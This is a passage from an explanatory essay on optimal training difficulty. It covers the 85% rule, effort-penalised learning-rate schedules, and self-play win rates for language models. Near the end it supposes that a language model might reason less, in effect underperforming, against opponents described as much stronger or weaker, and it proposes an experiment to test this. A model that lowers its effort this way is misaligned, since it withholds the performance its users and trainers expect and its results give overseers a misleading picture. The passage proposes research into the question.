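One well-known result about difficulty does concern machines, and it favors a success rate well above 50%. Robert Wilson and colleagues derived it in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning* (2019) for a learner that sorts items into two categories, such as dots drifting left or right on a screen. Noise blurs each item's signal, whose strength, Δ, is larger for easier items. The learner improves by following the gradient of its accuracy, which raises its precision, β.

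With bell-shaped noise, the learner is right with probability Φ(βΔ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small gain in precision raises this probability at the rate

Δ × φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For a given precision, this is largest when βΔ = 1, and the learner is then right 84% of the time. The table shows how the rate changes with difficulty for a learner with β = 1. It also splits the rate into the same two factors as the policy-gradient update, p(1 − p) and the rise in the log-odds of success.

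| Signal strength Δ | Accuracy | p(1 − p) | Rise in log-odds | Rate of improvement (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.13 | 1.81 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.86 | 0.11 |

At 50% accuracy the item carries no signal, so the learner is guessing and greater precision can't help, even though the variance is highest there. In a game between equals, the win rate is also 50%, but any improvement in a player's skill raises the chance of winning. If skill is a single number, a given improvement raises the log-odds of winning by the same amount against any opponent, so the opponent's strength matters only through p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning.

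Many language-model tasks resemble games more than two-choice questions in this respect. A maths problem can have countless possible answers, so a model that solves it half the time isn't guessing. Aiming for an 85% win rate in self-play would cut the outcome variance to 0.13 and roughly double the number of games needed, unless it were also easier to tell which moves were good in games against weaker opponents.

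Even for two-choice tasks, the best accuracy isn't always 85%. The same calculation gives about 82% or 75% when the noise has heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common. The derivation also assumes that the learner follows the average gradient exactly, whereas a trainer has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Wilson and colleagues supported the rule with simulations, including one of how monkeys learn to judge motion, but did not test it by training people. Their work is therefore weak evidence for setting school exercises at 85%, and even weaker evidence for choosing opponents in self-play.

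### Where effort could enter

Nothing prevents a designer from giving a program a cost of effort. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, charge a neural network for learning quickly. Its score is its performance, added up over the whole training period, minus a cost of βμ² at each moment. Here μ is the learning rate and β is now the price of effort. They prove that, if later rewards count as much as early ones, the best learning rate at any moment is

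μ = √((final performance − current performance) / β)

The final performance is the level the network would reach by the end of training under this schedule. The learning rate should start high and fall as the network approaches that level. If the network can expect to reach 90% accuracy, the gap is 0.4 when its accuracy is 50% and 0.1 when its accuracy is 80%, so the best learning rate at 80% is half the best rate at 50%. Penalizing effort four times as heavily also halves the learning rate.

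In the formula, a learner that expects no further improvement sets its learning rate to zero, which is a version of giving up. If performance stalls but the learner still expects to improve, the best course is to keep the same learning rate and wait.

A real learner can't know its final performance, so Njaradi and colleagues have it estimate that performance from memories of earlier training periods. In their tests, estimates that were wrong by up to 20% still gave better results than the best constant learning rate. A learner that remembers many hopeless matches might expect little from the next one and learn slowly even when it could improve. Their experiments, which used small networks on prediction tasks without opponents, don't test this. Njaradi and colleagues also say that standard machine learning puts no penalty on raising the learning rate, and they don't recommend their schedule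 for ordinary training.

A trainer could penalise effort without meaning to, by deducting reward from a language model for long answers. Suppose a win earns 1, every 100 tokens of reasoning lose 0.01, and another 100 tokens raise the log-odds of winning by 0.1. In an even match, the extra reasoning raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.025, more than the penalty. At a win rate of 1% or 99%, it adds only 0.1 points, worth 0.001, so training would favour shorter reasoning. Lazear and Rosen's condition would then apply to the model, and it would reason less against much stronger and much weaker opponents.

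A trained model's performance can also vary in ways that nobody designed. For example, the wording of a prompt can change how well a language model performs a task. A description of the opponent might have the same effect, especially since language models learn from human writing, in which players often resign or lose heart.

A direct test would keep the opponent the same and change only whether the model is told it is playing a champion or a beginner. Researchers would then compare the length of its reasoning and the quality of its moves in the two conditions. Playing the model against stronger opponents would not be enough, because they would lower its win rate regardless of its effort.

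If a model did work less against stronger opponents, training on results might be slow to correct it, because careful play would win only slightly more often than careless play. Working less would also make wins even rarer, so the results would provide even less information for training.
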